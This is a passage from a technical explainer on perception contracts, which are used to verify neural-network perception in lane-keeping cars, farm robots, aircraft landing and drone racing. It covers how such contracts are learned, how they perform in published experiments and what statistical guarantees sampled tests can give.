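| 2 cm | 0.003 rad (0.2°) | Any | Any |
| 1 m | 0.16 rad (9°) | 0.16 rad (9°) | Any |
| 1.2 m | 0.19 rad (11°) | 0.19 rad (11°) | 0.71 rad (41°) |

How much error a contract tolerates therefore depends heavily on the invariant its designers choose. A heading error of 0.2 rad at 1 m breaks the contract in the first two versions, but in one step it moves the car less than 6 mm farther from the line. After such a breach, the proof no longer covers the car, even though the car may not be about to leave the lane.

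The drawback of the loosest version is that it accepts any estimate from an aligned car until the car is almost 1.2 m from the line, then depends on perception to bring the car back from where perception may be weakest. Astorga and colleagues found that LaneNet often fails when the car is near the edge and its camera faces away from the centre of the lane, and that the controller then drives the car off the road. Relaxing the invariant cannot fix these cases, because the estimates really are unsafe.

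### How a contract differs from accuracy, error bounds and robustness

Average accuracy gives every error of the same size equal weight, regardless of where it occurs or its direction. For example, two networks might estimate the heading of an aligned car 1 m from the line. The first always reports that the car points 0.3 rad farther away from the line than it does. The second is exact 99 times out of 100 and otherwise wrong by 0.2 rad in the harmful direction. The second network's average error is only 0.002 rad, but it breaks the contract under the strict invariant, while the first network does not.

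A uniform error bound, such as "the distance is never off by more than 0.3 m", is a special case of a contract in which the permitted error is the same in every state. The bound can therefore be no larger than the error permitted in the state that tolerates the least. In the wall example, a robot exactly 0.8625 m from the wall has to brake, and any overestimate makes it drive on. The only uniform bound on overestimates that works for this checker is zero, although the contract permits errors of any size when the wall is farther away. Adding the 0.3 m margin to the checker's threshold solves this by enlarging M(x), which then includes every estimate up to 1.1625 m when the wall is close. Mitra and colleagues conclude that uniform bounds work in fairly constant surroundings but become too restrictive as conditions vary more.

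The errors a network actually makes also vary with the state. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the examples of camera images that blur at high speed and laser beams that reflect badly at certain angles. They divide the state space into regions and calculate a separate error bound for each from recorded runs. On a simulated car that climbs a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, these bounds produced much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time. They are simpler than the lane-keeping contract because they treat errors in both directions alike and hold only with a chosen probability. They are also based on the errors the network makes, whereas M_max is based on what the controller can tolerate.

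A planner can also use a bound that varies with the state to choose where a robot goes. *VISION-SLS* (2026) tests this on a standard problem where perception is more accurate in some places than others. The planner sends the robot through the more accurate region, which reduces uncertainty about its final position. Its safety guarantee depends on the bound being valid, as a contract's guarantee depends on conformance.

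Local robustness is different from satisfying a perception contract. A network is locally robust if its output changes little when a few pixels change, or when many pixels change slightly. The output can still be wrong. If a network reports 0.90 m for every image resembling one taken 0.60 m from the wall, it is locally robust around that image, but the robot crashes. A network whose estimate jumps between 2 m and 5 m on nearly identical images of a wall 3 m away is not robust, but it satisfies the wall contract. Fog can change almost every pixel by a large amount, so a foggy image is usually too different from the clear one for local robustness to cover it, whereas a contract covers fog if E includes it.

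Conforming to a contract is also a stronger property than having kept the robot safe so far. Astorga and colleagues describe a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road that points towards the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes, so the controller treats the car as being in the left one and holds its heading when it should steer right. The car still stays within the invariant at low speed, but not at higher speed. The contract has to hold for every speed that the model allows, so the estimate violates it in both cases.

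Under the steering formula, an aligned car 1 m from the line tolerates a heading error of 0.18 rad at 2.5 m/s but only 0.15 rad at 3.0 m/s, because the controller corrects distance errors more gently at higher speed. A contract for the whole speed range can therefore permit only 0.15 rad.

### Contracts that prove convergence

An invariant only keeps the robot out of danger. Under the strict lane-keeping contract, perception could report a heading error that makes the steering angle exactly zero at every step. The car would then drive parallel to the centre line, 1 m away from it, forever. Staying within some distance of the correct path is not enough for an aircraft that has to touch down on a runway.

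*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a stronger kind of contract for such cases. A Lyapunov function measures distance from the desired behaviour, as V does in the lane-keeping example, and decreases as the system runs. If it keeps decreasing until the system reaches a target region, the system converges to that region.

A Lyapunov perception contract keeps the conformance condition and changes the correctness condition. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, so f now gives the rate at which the state changes, and its second input is the estimate itself. Correctness requires a function W that is zero on the target region and positive everywhere else, such that

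∇V(x) · f(x, y) ≤ −W(x) for every x and every y in M(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes when the controller acts on the estimate y. Outside the target, V must therefore fall at a rate of at least W(x) for every permitted estimate. The real module returns only permitted estimates, so V falls for the real system too, and the system's distance from the target region tends to zero. Engineers can use the Lyapunov function of the controller with perfect perception as a first guess for V.

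The target has to be a region because no perception module is accurate enough to bring the system to a single point and hold it there. The lane-keeping invariant needed a threshold ρ for the same reason.

In the lane-keeping example, requiring convergence would only slightly reduce the tolerated heading error. If V has to fall by at least 1 mm per step, or 2 cm per second, when the aligned car is 1 m from the line, the tolerance shrinks from 0.159 to 0.152 rad. Closer to the line, the same required decrease takes up a larger share of the tolerance, which limits how small the target can be.

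Li and colleagues apply the idea to an aircraft that descends at 3 degrees and 10 m/s from 2,300 m away. The target region is V ≤ 6.48, which corresponds to a position error of 3.6 m when the aircraft's orientation is correct. They say these contracts strictly generalise contracts based on invariants.

Convergence alone does not guarantee that the aircraft reaches the target region before it lands. In the landing study, W is 0.001 everywhere outside the target. An aircraft that is 5 m off its path but correctly oriented has V = 12.5. If V fell only at this guaranteed rate, the aircraft would need about 100 minutes to reach the target region, but the approach lasts less than four minutes. V may actually fall far faster, but proving that the aircraft is on course at touchdown requires a larger W or a separate calculation of the reachable set.

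## How are perception contracts learned, and how well do they work?

Researchers learn perception contracts from samples of the perception software's output and from the equations for the controller and the robot's motion. To collect a sample, they place the robot in a known state, usually in a simulator, run the real perception software on the camera image, and record the estimate next to the true value. A solver can then use the equations to work out whether a given estimate would be dangerous.

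Sometimes a contract can't both guarantee safety and match the network's behavior, because the network returns dangerous estimates. The earlier algorithms keep the contract safe, even though the network will sometimes violate it. The later ones exclude some environment conditions, such as low sun, until the network's estimates satisfy the contract in the conditions that remain.

### The largest safe circle

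For their lane-keeping car, Hsieh and colleagues treat each estimate as a point on a plane, with distance and heading as its coordinates. The permitted set is a circle containing the points that perception may return. LaneNet's average error varies between parts of the lane, so the algorithm divides the car's possible positions and headings into a grid and treats each cell separately. The grid has eight strips across the lane, each 0.3 m wide, and 5, 10 or 20 bands of heading.

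1. Run LaneNet on images from the cell and pair each estimate with the true value.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the average estimate from the true value. This prediction is the centre of the circle.
3. Find the dangerous estimate that lies closest to the centre, over all the states in the cell.
4. Permit every estimate that is closer to the centre than that one.

Step 3 is an optimisation problem. If c(x) is the centre for the true state x, and R is the invariant, the radius has to be smaller than

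r* = min ‖y − c(x)‖ over all x in the cell and all y for which f(x, g(y)) is outside R

Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, computes this minimum together with a bound on its own error, and the algorithm subtracts the bound from the minimum to be safe. The radius is infinite if no estimate can break the invariant, and the permitted set is empty if the centre is dangerous.

Suppose an aligned car is 1 m from the centre line, the network has no average error, and the strict invariant requires that the car's deviation never increase. The nearest dangerous estimate is then about 0.16 away from the true value, almost entirely in the heading direction. The circle therefore allows heading errors of up to 0.16 rad and distance errors of up to 0.16 m. However, the controller tolerates a distance error of 1 m here, and any heading error in the harmless direction. The circle leaves out most of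 the harmless estimates because the nearest dangerous estimate limits its radius in every direction.

The circle must also be small enough for the state in its cell that tolerates the least error. Under the strict invariant, a cell that includes a perfectly centred and aligned car gets a radius of zero, because that state tolerates no error. Smaller cells help because fewer states share a cell with the least tolerant one, and because a straight line fits LaneNet's behaviour better over a short range. With the finest grid, more than 90 percent of LaneNet's test estimates fell inside the circle in several cells. The solver took about 18 minutes for all 160 cells. The share of estimates inside the circle also rose when Hsieh and colleagues tested on a two-lane road only, rather than on roads with two, four and six lanes, because the estimates varied less.

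These contracts are safe by construction, whatever LaneNet does. Hsieh and colleagues also checked this by inserting the contracts into the car's C code and running CBMC, a program that verifies such code. This check covers small differences between the equations and the code, which uses a different arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero. They also replaced LaneNet with the coarsest contract in 50 simulated drives of three seconds, choosing a random permitted estimate at each step. On average, the car strayed from its path about as much as it did with LaneNet. This is evidence that the contract describes typical behaviour, but random choices rarely produce the worst sequence of errors.

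The same algorithm worked on CropFollow, a navigation system for a small farm robot that drives under the leaves between two rows of crops 0.76 m apart. A ResNet-18 neural network estimates the robot's heading and its distance from the middle of the gap. If the robot turns more than 30 degrees, the camera image shows little but plants and the estimates become very inaccurate. The system was tested in simulated fields of corn and tobacco at several stages of growth. As with the car, the contracts fitted badly where the robot was already on course and where it was close to a row and facing it, and smaller cells improved the fit.

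### Formulas and counterexamples

Astorga and colleagues replace the circle with a logical formula, which can describe lopsided sets. They also require the formula to accept every harmless estimate in the training data. Their program, Perceptor, alternates between a learner and a checker.

1. A solver labels each training pair as harmless or dangerous, according to whether the estimate preserves the invariant.
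2. The learner builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "accept" or "reject". The tree has to classify every labelled pair correctly.
3. Gurobi searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant.
4. If Gurobi finds such a pair, the program adds it to the data as a dangerous example and returns to step 2. If there is none, the tree becomes the contract.

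The search in step 3 is needed because a good network produces few dangerous estimates. If the learner had only harmless examples, the simplest tree that fit them would accept everything. The counterexamples show the learner where estimates become dangerous. Programming researchers also alternate between learning and searching for counterexamples when they generate code from specifications.

Each question in the tree compares a sum or difference of the variables with a fixed number. Perceptor learned the following contract for a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre line and points 0.10 to 0.16 rad (6 to 9 degrees) towards it. Here a is the distance error in metres and b is the heading error in radians. Each error is positive if it makes the car look better placed than it is, either closer to the line or pointing more steeply towards it.

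- If a + b is less than 0.163, accept the estimate as long as b is less than 0.132.
- If a + b is 0.163 or more, accept the estimate only if a + b is less than 0.415 and the true distance, minus the true angle towards the line, minus the estimated angle, is at least 0.859.

An exact estimate passes, since a and b are both zero. So does any estimate that makes the car look worse placed in both respects, however large the errors. The second rule covers errors that partly cancel. Suppose the car is 0.9 m from the line and points 0.13 rad towards it. The rule allows perception to place the car only 0.4 m from the line if it also reports the car pointing 0.12 rad away from the line. The controller then still steers to the right.

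The same distance error with a correct heading fails the contract, although it would do no harm according to the steering formula. A learned contract can be stricter than the controller needs, because the learner only has to accept the harmless estimates that appear in its data. The contract's formula is readable, but it adds metres to radians, and its thresholds have no engineering meaning. An engineer could check it against a new image but would struggle to explain why the limit is 0.163.

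### Lane keeping and crop rows

Astorga and colleagues trained Perceptor on 24,144 pairs from simulated images of three types of road by day and at dawn. They divided the car's states into 40 regions and learned a contract for each. They call a region safe if every training estimate in it preserves the invariant. Under the relaxed invariant, which lets the deviation grow up to a threshold, 30 of the 40 regions were safe.

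Perceptor found contracts for all 30 safe regions in two settings. In the first, the car drove at a constant 2.8 m/s and the tree used only errors. In the second, the speed could be anything from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s and the tree could use the true and estimated values separately. There, Perceptor also found contracts for all 10 unsafe regions, averaging almost 15 minutes each. The other two combinations of speed and tree inputs produced contracts for 26 and 28 of the safe regions. Under the strict invariant, only 22 regions were safe, and Perceptor found contracts for 18 or 19 of them.

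The 30 out of 30 result is less impressive than it looks. If all the regions are as wide as the one in the example, half of them lie within 0.6 m of the centre line. By the model's equations, no single estimate can raise a car's deviation from there above about 0.78 in one step, and the relaxed invariant allows 1.0. Every estimate is therefore harmless in those 20 regions, and a contract that accepted all of them would be correct there. Only the 20 outer regions, which must include all 10 unsafe ones, tested whether the contracts could tell harmful estimates from harmless ones.

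Astorga and colleagues tested the contracts on new images from 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. They counted a contract as right when it accepted a harmless estimate or rejected a dangerous one. Under the relaxed invariant, the contracts were right 99.9 percent of the time in safe regions. In unsafe regions they were right 79.6 percent of the time when the tree used only errors and 88.6 percent when it used all the values.

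Astorga and colleagues call this figure precision, but it does not measure how safe LaneNet is, since a contract also gets credit for rejecting LaneNet's dangerous estimates. Nearly all the mistakes are rejections of harmless estimates, because Gurobi has already searched each contract for dangerous estimates that it would accept. Engineers who used these contracts as alarms on a test track would get false alarms but would rarely miss a dangerous estimate.

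Perceptor used 7,733 training pairs for CropFollow and found contracts for all 14 safe regions. It also found contracts for all 11 unsafe regions when the tree used all the values, but for only 4 when the tree used errors alone. On 400 new simulated runs, the contracts were right every time in safe regions. In unsafe regions, they were right 99.5 percent of the time with all the values and 83.3 percent with errors alone.

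Astorga and colleagues also compared their formulas with Hsieh and colleagues' circles on the lane-keeping car. They trained both on one road and tested them on three, under the relaxed invariant at constant speed.

| | Circles | Formulas using errors only | Formulas using all values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 5 s | 94 s | 98 s |
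| Harmless training estimates accepted, safe regions | 94.7% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Harmless training estimates accepted, unsafe regions | 50.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Right answers on test data, safe regions | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Right answers on test data, unsafe regions | 56.8% | 96.4% | 96.6% |

The circles are much quicker to compute than the formulas, and in the safe regions they do almost as well. The formulas are worth the extra computation where LaneNet makes dangerous errors, because a circle has to shrink on all sides to exclude those errors. In the worst region the circle accepted none of the harmless estimates, although it is counted as a contract in the table. The percentages for the formulas presumably leave out the regions where Perceptor found no formula.

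Perceptor can accept a contract without strictly proving it safe, as Astorga and colleagues acknowledge. Gurobi only approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returns a "counterexample" that the tree already rejects. A second solver, Z3, filters these out. If no counterexamples remain, Perceptor accepts the contract, even though Gurobi has not shown that no real counterexample exists.

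A contract for an unsafe region also does not solve the original problem. It correctly separates harmless estimates from dangerous ones, but some of LaneNet's estimates in the training data already violate it. The engineers must then improve the network or stop using it in some of the conditions where it fails.

### Shrinking the conditions until the proof succeeds

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li and colleagues automate the second option. Their algorithm, DaRePC, first fits a contract to the network's actual estimates and then checks whether the robot would be safe under that contract. If not, the algorithm removes some environment conditions and tries again. The remaining conditions are a candidate for the robot's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work and its makers argue it is safe. Hsieh and colleagues had already suggested using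 their own results to define such a domain, but left that work to the engineers.

The part that fits the contract, LearnContract, again uses a centre and a radius, but both now vary smoothly with the true state.

1. Choose the share of estimates that the contract should contain, such as 90 percent, and calculate how many samples are needed to check it.
2. Draw that many random combinations of states and conditions, and run the perception software on each.
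3. Fit a regression that predicts the estimate from the true state. This gives the centre.
4. Measure how far each estimate lies from the centre, and fit the radius by quantile regression.

Ordinary regression fits a curve through the middle of the data, while quantile regression fits one with a chosen share of the data below it. To do this, quantile regression penalises points above the curve more heavily than points below it. For a share of 91 percent, a point above the curve counts about ten times as much as a point the same distance below. The radius is therefore larger in states where the network is more erratic.

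DaRePC then replaces the perception module with this contract and computes the reachable set from the starting states. The safety requirement specifies the region where the robot has to be at each moment. There are three possible results.

- The reachable set always stays inside the required region. The algorithm returns the contract and the remaining conditions.
- At some moment the reachable set lies completely outside the region. The algorithm returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
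- The reachable set lies partly outside. The robot may be unsafe, or the calculation may be too coarse to tell. The algorithm splits the starting states into two groups, removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, learns a new contract and repeats the calculation.

The algorithm always keeps one nominal condition, such as clear air and normal light, in which the robot can complete its task. Li and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the algorithm eventually stops with either a contract or a counterexample. They assume that the robot meets or misses the requirement by some margin, however small. They also assume that the contract conforms and that it converges to the network's actual estimates as the conditions narrow to the nominal one.

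In a check of the narrowing on 80,000 samples from an aircraft landing system, three rounds of removals left 71,215 samples and six rounds left 62,638. Each new contract lay inside the previous one and still contained the network's estimates in nominal conditions. But the theorem does not limit how much the algorithm removes, so the algorithm could stop with a range of conditions too narrow to be useful.

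### Sun glare at normal brightness

The landing system, AutoLand, is a prototype that Li and colleagues developed with industry partners for airports that lack expensive radio landing equipment. A neural network called U-Net finds known points on the runway in the image from the aircraft's front camera, and a geometric calculation uses where they appear to work out the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway. Leaving them is not a crash, but the aircraft has to abandon the approach, which is costly.

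In a simulator, Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as the nominal value. They also varied the angle of the sun, represented by a spotlight, from −0.1 to 0.6 rad relative to the runway (about −6 to 34 degrees). DaRePC found a contract after 12 rounds.

Many of the conditions it removed were predictable, with brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. But it also removed some conditions with normal brightness, from 0.95 to 1.1, and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 rad (14 to 23 degrees). Li and colleagues found that glare in these conditions made the runway too bright for the network to detect its points. The system worked reliably with the sun at the same angles and brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, because the sun made up for the dim light.

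Separate limits on brightness and sun angle cannot describe the accepted conditions. For example, a brightness limit of 0.6 to 1.15 includes the glare and excludes the dim scenes in which the aircraft can land. An engineer who set separate limits would probably have got both cases wrong, which is a good reason to search for the accepted conditions by computer.

The contract contained 92.4 percent of the sampled estimates, above the target of 90 percent. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the accepted conditions, and all 30 met the requirement. Of 10 landings in the conditions the algorithm had removed, 8 violated the requirement and 2 met it, so the algorithm had also removed some conditions in which the aircraft would have landed normally.

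The theorem alone does not explain the 30 good landings. It requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, but about 410 of the 30,000 estimates in those landings did not, an average of almost 14 per landing. One landing even left the computed reachable set, though it stayed within the required boxes. The system evidently has some tolerance for occasional bad estimates, which the proof does not account for.

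DaRePC can also report failure. The 30 landings began inside a box 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high. When Li and colleagues enlarged it to 30 m long and 40 m high, the algorithm returned a counterexample, a smaller group of starting positions from which the aircraft would leave the required boxes. A counterexample is certain only if the contract contains every estimate, so they simulated 30 more landings from those positions, and all of them failed.

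### A drone race in the fog

The second test, DroneRace, was harder. A small drone had to fly through a series of gates in a laboratory while staying inside a tube-shaped region. Li and colleagues used a technique called neural radiance fields to build a photorealistic simulator of the room from photographs, then varied the fog and light. The table compares the two experiments.

| | AutoLand | DroneRace |
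|---|---|---|
| Variables in the true state | 6 | 12 |
| Conditions varied | Ambient light, sun angle | Ambient light, fog |
| Starting positions | 10 m × 10 m × 4 m | 2 cm × 2 cm × 2 cm |
| Target share of estimates inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share of samples inside the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Flights in accepted conditions that met the requirement | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
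| Flights in removed conditions that broke it | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70 percent because the drone's perception is very sensitive to its surroundings. A contract that leaves out more than a quarter of the sampled estimates is a weak basis for a proof, even though the simulated flights went well. The algorithm needed 23 rounds of removals, and the remaining conditions formed a compact region around clear air and bright light. This result confirmed that the drone works when visibility is good, which is less surprising than the finding about glare.

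The drone's perception uses a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the drone's position, moves them forward with a model of its motion, and discards those that don't match the latest image. The estimate therefore depends on the recent flight as well as the current state, contrary to what the safety theorem assumes. Sharp turns, for example, can make the estimate less accurate. Li and colleagues dealt with this by drawing their samples along the planned route. This makes the contract realistic for that route, but a different route through the same room would need new samples.

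### From one approach to every nearby state

A reachable set covers only flights that begin in the chosen starting states. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* adapts the algorithm to learn contracts that prove convergence from anywhere in a region. The new version, DaReLPC, learns the contract in the same way but replaces the reachable set with a check over a fine grid of the region. For each cell, a tool called CROWN computes an upper limit on how fast the aircraft's deviation from its path could change under any estimate the contract permits. If that limit is negative in every cell outside the target, the deviation always shrinks there and the proof is complete. Otherwise the algorithm removes some conditions and learns the contract again.

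DaReLPC has no equivalent of DaRePC's counterexamples. Li and colleagues prove that it finds a contract if the aircraft converges in nominal conditions, but if the aircraft does not converge even then, there is no contract to find. The check also becomes harder to pass as the region grows, because a large perception error anywhere in the region can make the condition fail.

They applied DaReLPC to a version of AutoLand that uses the camera only to estimate its position and measures its orientation with gyroscopes. They used one set of images from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as before, and another from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with brightness from 0.6 to 1 and snow levels from 0 to 0.4. DaReLPC found a contract and a range of acceptable conditions for both sets. As with DaRePC, separate limits on each factor could not describe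 those ranges. The Google Earth images show real airports instead of modelled ones, but the researchers still controlled the brightness and snow.

### What the simulators leave out

AutoLand and DroneRace used the perception code that runs on the real systems, but simulators supplied the images and motion. Simulation makes the method practical, since tens of thousands of samples with known true states would be slow and expensive to collect in flight. The resulting contract therefore describes how the network responds to simulated glare and fog.

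Each experiment varied only two conditions. Li and colleagues also analysed AutoLand in fog and rain but published no figures for those conditions. A real landing approach can combine fog, rain, a wet runway, worn markings and a dirty lens. DaRePC can remove only the conditions that someone thought to vary. If every training image came from a clean lens, the contract assumes a clean lens without stating it.

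Adding factors greatly increases the work, because each one multiplies the number of cells in a grid. Hsieh and colleagues raised this problem for the state variables and tried replacing their grid with bands of equal deviation from the correct path. They got broadly similar results, and the number of bands does not have to grow with the number of variables. *Refining Perception Contracts* adds that the guarantees hold only if the mix of states and conditions encountered in use matches the mix in the samples.

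Camera geometry is another source of variation. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) considers a landing system built much like AutoLand, in which a network detects key points and later stages use them to compute the aircraft's pose. The paper models changes to the image as continuous, physically plausible transformations of bounded size. These include changes that light and weather settings leave out, though the paper does not learn a contract.

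Removing conditions such as glare from the proof also means that whoever operates the aircraft has to recognise them before the approach begins. AutoLand's limits are in the simulator's units, and a brightness of 0.6 has no obvious equivalent on a light meter. Until engineers translate the accepted conditions into something a crew or a sensor can measure, the contract is more useful for planning tests than for deciding whether to land.

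In 2023, Li and colleagues said they planned to test DaRePC on real hardware. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned an inverse contract, like the one that Miao and colleagues use. In their experiments, a controller using this contract landed a quadcopter safely despite perception errors, while one without it failed. In 2024, the science magazine Nautilus reported that the strategy was helping to land drones on aircraft carriers and that Boeing planned to test it on an experimental aircraft.

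## What does a contract tested on samples guarantee?

The safety theorem for perception contracts requires every estimate to conform to the contract, in every state of the invariant and under every condition the contract covers. A test on samples shows only what percentage of those samples conformed, and engineers usually have to rely on that percentage. Miao and colleagues, for example, check conformance on recorded inputs and outputs because their perception software depends on its surroundings in complex ways.

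Statistics can at least say how far to trust the percentage. Engineers draw n random combinations of states and conditions, run the perception module on each, and find that a share p̂ of the estimates lies inside the contract. Let p be the probability that another estimate, drawn in the same way, conforms. Li and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

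p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

To keep the gap between p̂ and the bound to ε with confidence 1 − δ, engineers need n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) samples. For their landing system, AutoLand, Li and colleagues wanted a gap of 1 percentage point at 99.9 percent confidence, so ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. That requires 6.908 / 0.0002, or about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. Halving the gap would require four times as many samples.

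The bound does not depend on the size of the network, so it works for perception software that is far too large to analyse. But it never completely rules out violations. Even if all 40,000 samples had conformed, it would still allow almost 1 percent of estimates to violate the contract.

### Fitting and testing on the same samples

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if engineers fix the contract before they draw the samples. Li and colleagues' procedure, LearnContract, uses the same samples to fit the contract and to count how often it holds. In an extreme case, a contract that permits only the one estimate observed in each sampled state would contain 100 percent of the samples and almost none of the next batch.

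LearnContract fits smooth curves, which can't memorise 40,000 points in this way, so the error is probably small. Still, the 92.4 percent reported for AutoLand is not the kind of measurement the inequality requires, because Li and colleagues set the target at 91 percent, and quantile regression comes close to its target on the data it was fitted to, however erratic the network is.

A wider bound accounts for the fitting. If the procedure chooses its contract from K candidates, replacing 1/δ with K/δ makes the inequality hold for all of them at once. With a million candidates, the same gap and confidence would take about 104,000 samples instead of 34,500.

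Holding some data back is simpler. Engineers fit the contract on one batch, freeze it, and test it on another batch, and the inequality then applies as written. AutoLand's simulated landings produced new estimates after the fitting, but they all came from only 30 landings, so they were not independent samples.

Conformal calibration uses the held-back data to set the size of the contract as well. Engineers first fit the centre of the permitted set on other data. They then choose a failure rate α and do the following:

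1. Measure how far each of the N held-back estimates lies from the centre.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the distance at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the radius.

A new estimate falls within this radius with probability at least 1 − α. The only assumption is that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. The new estimate's distance is then equally likely to have any of the N + 1 ranks. With 999 held-back estimates and α at 1 percent, the radius is the 990th smallest distance. The probability is an average over possible batches of held-back data, so the radius from an unlucky batch can cover a new estimate with probability somewhat below 1 − α.

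Geng and colleagues kept these steps separate for their simulated hill-climbing car. They used 500 of 4,000 runs to divide the car's states into regions, 1,500 to set an error bound for each region, and 2,000 to test the result. They aimed for 95 percent of runs to stay within the bounds throughout. On the test runs, between 94.7 and 96.1 percent did, depending on the number of regions.

### From frames to missions

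A robot needs many good estimates in a row, so it can have a poor chance of completing a mission without a violation even when a high percentage of frames conform to the contract. A one-minute mission with ten camera frames per second has 600 frames. If each frame violates the contract with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of no violation is (1 − q)^600.

| Frames that conform | Chance that all 600 conform |
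|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 94% |
| 99.9983% | 99% |

For a 99 percent chance of no violation, q has to be 1 − 0.99^(1/600), or about 1.7 in 100,000. A gap of 1 percentage point, which took 34,500 samples, is about 600 times too coarse to show that q is that small.

When engineers observe no failures, they can use a sharper bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of n independent samples without a failure would be (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about ln(20)/q. For the rate required here, about 180,000 samples without a failure are enough to show it at 95 percent confidence. One failure among them would raise the number needed to about 283,000. Hoeffding's inequality would require more than five billion samples because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare.

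### Errors that come in runs

Neighbouring camera frames look nearly the same, so a network that misreads one will often misread the next. The share of missions affected therefore depends on how violations cluster as well as how often they occur. If a module violates its contract in 1 percent of frames and the violations are independent, 99.8 percent of 600-frame missions contain at least one. If the violations come in blocks of 30 frames, about 18 percent do. If low sun causes violations in every frame of some missions and none of the others, 1 percent do.

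However violations are distributed across missions, the share of missions with a violation can't exceed 600 times the per-frame violation rate. A rate of 1 in 60,000 is therefore enough to meet the 99 percent target. Clustering makes the rate harder to establish, though, because 180,000 frames from a few hundred missions give far less information than 180,000 independent samples.

Counting missions instead of frames avoids any assumption about how errors within a mission are related. If 299 missions pass without a violation, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of missions contain one. Those missions contain 179,400 frames, almost the same amount of data as before. The missions must still be independent and typical of later ones, so 299 approaches flown on one clear afternoon would not support this conclusion.

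Geng and colleagues also treat each whole run as one sample. They score a run in each region by its largest error there, so errors within a run may be related in any way. The older method calibrates each time step separately and divides the permitted failure rate among the steps. With 90 steps and a 5 percent rate for the run, each step gets 0.056 percent. The conformal formula then requires at least 1,799 runs for a finite bound, more than the 1,500 that Geng and colleagues had for calibration.

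Counting contract violations can also greatly overstate the danger, because a violation does not always lead to an accident. In AutoLand's 30 simulated landings, some estimates broke the contract, but every landing met the safety requirement.

How many bad frames a controller can survive again depends on how they cluster. Suppose a controller can cope with two bad frames in a row but not three. If errors occur independently in 1 percent of frames, the chance of three in a row during a 600-frame mission is only about 0.06 percent. If the same share of bad frames comes in blocks of 30, tolerating two in a row doesn't help, and about 18 percent of missions are in danger. The percentage of conforming frames is the same in both cases, so engineers also need to measure how long the bad stretches last. To use such a tolerance in a proof, they would have to show that the robot can recover from every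 state it could reach during a bad stretch, which the one-step safety theorem does not cover.

### Several sensors instead of more samples

In their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety driving model, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that taking a majority vote of three separate sensing systems, for example ones built from cameras, radar and laser scanners, requires much less test data than relying on one system. They aim for about one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion, which would take on the order of a billion samples to show for a single system. If each of the three systems fails once in 100,000 cases and the failures are independent, at least two fail together in about 3 × (1/100,000)² of cases, or 3 in 10 billion. Testing each system separately would then take on the order of 100,000 samples.

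However, the failures may coincide. Suppose that each of the three systems fails only in heavy snow, which makes up one case in 10,000, and fails in a tenth of those cases. Each system then fails once in 100,000 cases overall and would pass its separate test. But even if their failures in snow are otherwise unrelated, at least two systems fail together in 2.8 percent of snow cases, or 2.8 in a million cases overall. That is more than 9,000 times the rate expected if failures were independent across all cases.

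Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by multiplying the joint failure rate by a constant. In the snow example, this constant would have to be 10,000, and engineers could not estimate it from separate tests. They would have to observe joint failures, the rare events that the argument was meant to let them avoid counting. They could do this with little testing only if they knew in advance to test in snow. Redundancy probably helps a great deal, because different kinds of sensors do fail for different physical reasons, but the reduction in test data is much less certain.

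### Replacing perception with a table

A contract treats an estimate as either permitted or not, so it gives no guarantee when some estimates fall outside it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* handles this case for the taxiing network TaxiNet with probabilistic abstraction, which replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often each estimate occurs in each true state. Engineers fill in the table by running the network on labelled images and dividing the count for each estimate by the total for that state. The table, the controller and the dynamics together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

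The result depends heavily on which images go into the table. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits TaxiNet's images by lighting. The network placed the aircraft's heading in the correct one of three ranges in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred on the taxiway and pointing straight, the network was right in 964 bright images and wrongly reported a turn to one side in 44. In dark images, it was right in 499 and wrongly reported a turn to that same side in 621.

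Watson and colleagues therefore built separate tables for bright and dark conditions and joined them into sequences of 20 time steps each. They also tried a pooled table, which treats the light as changing at random at every step. The results below give the chance that the aircraft exceeds its limits of 8 m and 35 degrees. Each starting condition holds with at least 90 percent probability; otherwise, the aircraft may start in the worst possible state.

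| Light in the first and second 20 steps | Starts centred and straight | Starts within 4.8 m of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
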